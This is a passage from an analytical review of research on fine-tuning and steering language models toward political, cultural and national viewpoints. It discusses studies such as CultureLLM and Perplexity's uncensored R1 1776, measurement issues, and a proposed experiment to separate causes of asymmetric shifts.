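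Unlike the economics datasets, the music datasets moved models further right than left. By averages calculated from the appendix, training on answers in the voice of a conservative country fan moved GPT-4.1 0.22 to the right on the ten topics, while training on answers in the voice of a progressive hip-hop fan moved it 0.15 to the left. On the Pew questions, the shifts were 0.105 and 0.029. Gemma also moved further right than left, by both the judge's scores and the forced choices. There was no balanced music set, so part of this could be a general effect of the training. Still, if right-wing positions were inherently hard to reach, training on a hundred short answers about songs shouldn't have moved the models toward them so easily.

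### What happens when the data are diluted

Developers rarely fine-tune on political material alone. Graham and colleagues therefore retrained both economics copies of GPT-4.1 with 200 general examples added to the 200 economic ones. The added examples covered programming, productivity and practical tasks and had no obvious political content. The left-trained copy still moved significantly left on all ten topics, by an average of 0.10, about half the original shift. The right-trained copy moved significantly right only on the environment and on science and technology, and its average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02.

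The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, and that training against this lean loses more when other data dilute it. Their results have a simpler explanation too. The gap between the two copies shrank from about 0.40 to 0.12, and the midpoint between them moved about 0.04 to the left:

midpoint before mixing: (−0.20 + 0.19) / 2 ≈ 0

midpoint after mixing: (−0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.04

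If the general examples alone moved GPT-4.1 0.04 to the left, then mixing weakened both political effects equally, to about 0.06 each. Such a shift is quite possible, because training on Alpaca, another general set, moved Llama-2 to the left in Chen and colleagues' control run. The general examples could also have restored the friendly assistant style. Even without mixing, that style weakened the effect of the right-wing economics data more than that of the left-wing data. Training a copy on only the 200 general examples would show how much of the difference they caused.

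Graham and colleagues report the same imbalance for extreme answers, but their test can't establish it because the prompts were designed to elicit hard-right views. Mixing brought the right-trained copy most of the way back to the original model's safety score and hardly changed the left-trained copy's score, but the left-trained copy had never become more extreme on these prompts. Testing whether mixing also reduces left-wing extremism would require prompts about revolutionary violence and similar subjects.

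### Safety training, judges and the algorithm

The models' starting points explain the economic results of prompting and many of the larger rightward shifts after fine-tuning. They don't explain Llama's answers on immigration or Bućan and colleagues' social results. Developers' efforts to make models safe could explain some of the rest, because a model that has learned to avoid demeaning minorities should be harder to move toward certain right-wing positions than toward others.

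Hagendorff cites research in which models often kept giving left-leaning answers even when the prompts were meant to draw out conservative views. The newer prompting results don't support a general barrier of this kind. All seven of Bućan and colleagues' models crossed the midpoint of the government axis under the authoritarian prompts. It remains plausible that models are harder to shift on particular subjects.

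Work cited by Wachter and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data are harmless, so it should reduce this kind of resistance. A prompt leaves safety training intact, so right-wing positions may be harder to reach with a few examples in a prompt than by fine-tuning. Results from one method therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

Model-written examples and model judges can each create a false imbalance. The model that wrote Chen and colleagues' data produced mild right-wing answers on gender and race. The right-leaning economics answers could have the opposite flaw, because Graham and colleagues generated them with the same market-economist instruction that moved GPT-4.1 much further than its left-wing counterpart did. If the model that wrote the training data responded in the same way, the right-leaning economics set was the more partisan of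 the two, and the nearly equal shifts in GPT-4.1 would mean that the left-leaning data had more effect relative to its strength. Scoring both sets of training answers with the same judge, as Chen and colleagues did, would test this. A left-leaning judge could also treat mild left-wing replies as neutral and mild right-wing ones as clearly right-wing, or fail to distinguish degrees of conservatism.

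The least likely explanation is that the training algorithm favours one political side. Under supervised fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues' economic data moved Llama further left on immigration and GPT-3.5 further right. Graham and colleagues' country-music answers moved GPT-4.1 further than their hip-hop answers did, but the economics data showed the opposite imbalance on most measures when shifts were measured from the balanced copy. A fixed bias towards the left or right would appear in the same direction in all these runs, unless other influences were large enough to hide it. An algorithm can still favour whichever stance is already common in a model's answers, as DPO does in some settings. In a left-leaning chatbot this may look like a bias towards the left, but it should reverse in a right-leaning one.

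### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study described here varies the starting point, the data and the algorithm separately. An experiment could do so by first making three starting models from one base model: one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Researchers would then train a separate copy of each starting model for every combination of data (left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced) and algorithm (supervised fine-tuning, DPO or PPO).

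The data would need more care than in earlier studies. Each question should have a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of the same length and tone, and people from both parties should rate how strongly each answer takes its side. The researchers would keep only pairs with similar ratings, which could remove much of the material. On Chen and colleagues' gender questions, GPT-4 judged only about 430 of roughly 1,000 right-wing answers to be right-leaning at all. DPO could then use the same pairs in both directions, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

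Each explanation would predict a different pattern:

| If the imbalance comes from | then it should |
|---|---|
| the starting point | reverse between the left and right starting models and nearly vanish at the centre |
| unequal examples | vanish once the answers are equally partisan |
| safety training | vanish in versions of the starting models that had no safety training |
| the judge | vanish on forced choices and phrase counts |
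| a political preference in the algorithm | favour the same side from every starting model, and change with the algorithm |

Final scores alone wouldn't show whether one direction is harder to reach, so researchers should also count how many examples it takes to move a model the same distance each way. They should measure that distance in log-odds, because a given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0% and 100%. Suppose 100 left-leaning examples move a central model from 50% left-leaning answers to 73%, a change of about 1 in log-odds. If it takes 250 right-leaning examples to move the same model from 50% to 27%, moving it right takes two and a half times as many examples as moving it left. Neutral answers would need a separate count, because the right-trained Llama became more neutral on immigration without becoming much more conservative.

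The last measurement is how much of the change survives further training. After the political training, every copy would go through the same non-political training, and the researchers would compare each partisan copy with the balanced one before and after. If the left copy's distance from the balanced copy fell from 1 to 0.5 in log-odds and the right copy's fell from 1 to 0.1, five times as much of the left-wing change would have survived. Comparing with the balanced copy removes any general drift caused by the later training, which the mixing experiment on GPT-4.1 couldn't do.

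The starting models pose the hardest problem. If researchers make a right-leaning starting model by fine-tuning a left-leaning one, the new leaning may be shallow, and the model may return to the left easily because of its earlier training. Ji and colleagues found that kind of rebound in models trained on film reviews and safe replies. A stronger design would add small models pretrained from scratch on text with different political balances, so that at least some of the starting models had leanings as deeply learned as those of ordinary chatbots.

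Most of this experiment would take little compute. Graham and colleagues trained 16 adapters for Gemma-3 in about 1.3 hours on a single processor. Three starting models, three kinds of data, three algorithms and five repetitions make 135 runs, or about 11 hours at that rate, though DPO and PPO would take longer than supervised training. Pretraining even small models would take far more compute than all the fine-tuning together.

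## Fine-tuning toward cultural and national viewpoints

Researchers can turn a left-wing dataset into a right-wing one by keeping the questions and swapping the answers. A dataset of Turkish views has no such opposite, since Turkey may differ from Germany mainly on one subject and from Korea on another. The question is therefore whether the same method brings a model about equally close to each population, rather than how far it moves the model.

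Most of this work uses targets from the World Values Survey, which has covered people's views on religion, family, politics and morals in more than 90 countries since 1981.

### Fifty survey questions, nine cultures

*CultureLLM*, by Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), is an early and much-copied method. It used 50 questions from the survey, defined nine cultures by language, and took each culture's average answer as the target. Where several countries share a language, it averaged over two of them, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic target was "strongly agree" and the English target, taken from the United States, was "disagree".

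Fifty examples are very few, so the researchers had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways, then made two versions of each rewording by replacing words with synonyms. This produced 500 more examples with the same recorded answers. Fine-tuning a copy of GPT-3.5 for one culture cost about six dollars.

In the main test, the copies judged whether each of 68,607 texts in the nine languages was offensive, hateful, biased and so on, rather than answering opinion questions. On average, they scored 8.1% better than the original GPT-3.5, while a single model trained on all nine cultures gained a little over 4%. The Korean copy showed no obvious improvement, and Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying models had been trained on too little Korean material. But when Gemini Pro compared the copies with GPT-3.5 on 65 open-ended questions, the Korean copy won by the widest margin of the nine, and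 only the Turkish copy lost.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tried the recipe on newer open models, with Greek as a tenth culture. They wanted to know whether each culture's copy was the best one for that culture, and measured this with

D = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own copy / best score of any copy)

where all the scores for a culture come from the same texts. If the Korean copy scores 30 on Korean texts and the best of the ten copies scores 40, Korean contributes 0.75. A D of 1 means that every copy is the best at its own culture. The copies of Llama-3.1-8B's chat version reached only 0.76, so training on Korean answers had not reliably made a model better at Korean texts than training on someone else's answers.

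The base model's average score rose from 23.8 to 27.2 after training, but the chat version's fell from 30.0 to 28.0, with the biggest loss in Spanish. The share of unusable replies fell from 20% to 15% for the base model and from 21% to 11% for the chat version. Some of the apparent cultural learning was therefore just better instruction-following, much like the changes in answering habits that distort political questionnaires. Results improved when Adilazuarda and colleagues added richer material describing social norms in everyday situations. D rose to 0.89 for Llama, but by only 0.02 for Gemma and Qwen.

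### More accurate but too uniform

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained models on individual people's answers instead of national averages. Each example described a real respondent's country, age, sex, religion and general outlook in about 60 words, and the model had to predict that person's answer. The training set had 100,000 answers from people in 12 countries to 15 questions, and the test used six other questions.

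Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how much of the disagreement within a country survived:

spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do. The table shows results for one model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, as it was trained into the assistant Tülu 3 and then fine-tuned on the survey. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

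| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread retained, Western countries | Spread retained, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Survey training made the model's answers both more accurate and more uniform. Its answers for Nigeria varied least, with a remaining spread of 0.11. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this loss of variety, because always giving each country's most common answer would score 63.2% with no spread. Most of the gap between Western and other countries, however, arose before the model saw any survey data, when ordinary supervised fine-tuning turned the base model into an assistant.

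One of the six test questions asks whether a man can ever be justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model predicted 1 for all 1,544 respondents. GPT-4o did the same without any survey training, although the Kenyan average was 3.44. Most developers would want an assistant to answer 1 when asked for its own view, but that answer is wrong as a prediction of what Kenyans told the survey, so an alignment goal conflicts with a cultural target here.

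Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss of variation between countries. They fine-tuned six models on answers from 14 countries, with 20 respondents from each, and asked the models to answer as people from different places. Their diversity score is zero if the answers never differ between countries. Real respondents scored 37.9, and the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. Every fine-tuned model scored below 11, even though its agreement with real respondents had improved. A copy of Gemma-2 trained without American or Australian data scored 0.5, meaning it gave nearly the same answers for every country.

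Correcting a model for one group can also make it worse for another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested three models on a survey question about how important God is in people's lives, from 1 to 10. When Bielik, a Polish model, played American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, it answered 5 about 90% of the time, though 37% of the real men chose 10. The researchers then trained Bielik on fewer than 1,200 answers to other survey questions from the five groups it matched worst. The error fell by 16.8%, and the model improved for all five groups. But the groups it matched worst, previously elderly Americans, were now elderly Chinese people.

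Bielik may simply have learned to sound more religious in every role. That would bring its answers closer to those of Americans, who average 6.7 on the question, but further from those of Chinese respondents, who average 2.8. Fine-tuning would then have moved the model along one axis, much as political fine-tuning does, without teaching it to tell the two countries apart.

### Training away a state-approved stance

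Perplexity's *R1 1776* is a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The original often avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated the government's position on them. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it to answer questions about those subjects.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of the dataset. Experts listed about 300 censored topics, and Perplexity built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. It used the classifier to find user prompts on these topics, kept those that users had agreed to let it train on, and removed any that contained personal details. This left 40,000 prompts. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the team gathered factual answers to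 them.

eWeek describes one of the company's examples, a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. The retrained model analysed the financial risks, including possible Chinese retaliation against American firms. Perplexity reports that it checked the model on more than 1,000 prompts in several languages, using human raters and model judges, and that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

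*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), an independent audit, found that the change was fragile. It compared two versions of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776, one at full precision and one that stored each weight in 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics, and the full-precision version refused none of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving customers the 8-bit version, a problem it fixed by 8 April 2025. Rounding may have erased some of the small changes that retraining had made to the weights. If so, the retraining had suppressed the old behaviour without removing most of it, which would resemble the rebound that Ji and colleagues found in other fine-tuned models.

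A model can stop refusing questions and still present events the official way, so *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) scores refusals and state-aligned framing separately. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that a Qwen model kept using official vocabulary in Chinese after it stopped refusing, which an English-only test would have missed.

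R1 1776 supports the steerability claim at a much larger scale than the academic experiments do. It provides little evidence about neutrality, because nobody has trained a comparison model on the same 40,000 prompts with answers that defend the official position. *R1dacted* (2025) offers some evidence about where R1's stance came from. It gave 10,030 prompts that R1 censors to DeepSeek-V3, the same company's general model, which contributed to R1's training, and V3 censored only 13.4% of them. Choosing prompts that R1 was already known to censor exaggerates the contrast, but a gap this wide still suggests that much of R1's censorship came from how DeepSeek trained that particular model, and not simply from Chinese text on the web.

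### One political direction in several languages

A model's political tilt can vary with the language of the prompt. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested seven open chat models on the Political Compass in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt in each. Nearly every model gave some of its most libertarian-left answers in English. Larger models leaned further libertarian-left in most languages, but often not in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish or Persian. In Turkish, the smaller Aya-Expanse model scored in the authoritarian-right quadrant. The Compass is a Western instrument, so a model's score in Turkish doesn't measure how close it is to Turkish opinion.

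The researchers also tried steering Llama-3.1-8B through its attention heads in languages other than English. For each head, they recorded its average output on 1,280 liberal texts and on 1,280 conservative ones, all in English. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v. As the model writes, the intervention changes the head's output to

original output + α · σ · v

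where α sets the strength of the push and σ adjusts for how much that head normally varies. Reversing v pushes the model the other way.

Directions taken from English texts also moved Llama's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, so its internal distinction between left and right must be partly shared across these languages. Fine-tuning can't show this as clearly, because a fine-tuned model's new answers may depend on something it has just learned. The result suggests that some of the bundles of opinions that models learn in pretraining apply in more than one language.

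Steering also helps test the neutrality claim, because it involves no loss function and the two pushes are exactly equal and opposite. The results were still uneven. At a strength of 25, pushing the model left in Turkish made about 33 of its 62 answers unusable, while pushing it right affected almost none. In Romanian the pattern was reversed, with about 26 unusable answers after a push to the right and 4 or 5 after a push to the left. The test covers only one model and a few languages, but it shows that uneven results can arise without a training algorithm.

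### Why some cultures gain less

Scarce pretraining text is the usual explanation for uneven results, but the evidence for it is mixed. It would explain why Korean gained nothing on CultureLLM's classification tests, but not why it gained most on the open-ended questions. In Ziaei's study, the base model's answers kept as much spread for Nigeria and its group as for Western countries, which would be unexpected if pretraining were the problem. However, those answers were more scattered than people's, and random noise could hide a gap. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested nine pairings of model and country, and the largest error came from the Chinese-made Qwen3-4B playing Chinese people, where a home advantage should have been strongest. Even if scarce text does matter, it would not count against the neutrality claim, because it is a difference in the starting point.

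Survey averages are a separate problem because they can hide disagreement. If half a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10, a model that learns the average perfectly will answer 5.5, a view that nobody holds. Averaging Jordan with Iraq also hides disagreement between the two countries. This fault is in the training target, so it doesn't affect the neutrality claim either. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ziaei used individual answers and the spread of answers still shrank.

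Training data written by a model can reflect that model's stereotype of a culture instead of the culture itself. CultureLLM is partly protected, because GPT-4 rewrote only the questions and the answers came from the survey. Even so, GPT-4 changed one question about making one's parents proud into one about bringing them "vanity", and the original answer stayed attached. The risk is greater when a model also writes the answers. Such stereotypes are part of the training data, so an algorithm that reproduced them accurately would add no bias of its own.

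Testing a model on the same survey used to train it exaggerates its progress, as in *Aligned but Flattened*, where the training and test answers came from the same wave. Ziaei kept the test questions separate, but two of the six had helped determine the descriptions of respondents. Leaving those two out didn't change the main pattern. A flaw like this affects the measurement and isn't evidence of how the algorithm treats different cultures.

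The training objective is the one explanation that bears directly on the algorithm. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents answer "yes" and 40% answer "no", and let q be the model's probability of "yes". The supervised loss, averaged over the respondents, is

−0.6 · log q − 0.4 · log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the ideal result preserves the disagreement. (Ziaei writes that this kind of loss drives a model toward the average answer, but that is true of squared error.) Now suppose that training instead rewards each answer by the share of people who gave it. The average reward is

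0.6q + 0.4(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 1. A model that matched the population would earn 0.52, and one that always said "yes" would earn 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to drop the minority view.

Ziaei tried such a reward on Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The spread retained was 0.21, compared with 0.70 under a reward for exact matches, 0.62 after DPO, 0.68 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.73 for the original model. The supervised figure may be too low, because in that test the model always gave its most likely answer, which hides any disagreement it had learned. Ziaei ruled this out for the DPO copies, whose spread barely recovered when their answers were sampled from their own probabilities.

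The choice of objective can affect how much of a minority view survives, which supports the third position. But if 60% had answered "no", the same reward would have driven the model to "no". The reward favours majorities, not the left, the right or a particular country, so it doesn't refute the neutrality claim in the sense used here. To refute it, an algorithm would have to serve the same cultures worse even when the starting model served all of them equally well and the data were equally good, and switching to a different algorithm would have to close the gap. The nearest thing to such a test supports neutrality. Qwen retained almost as much spread for non-Western countries as for Western ones at the start, and neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO opened a substantial gap between them.
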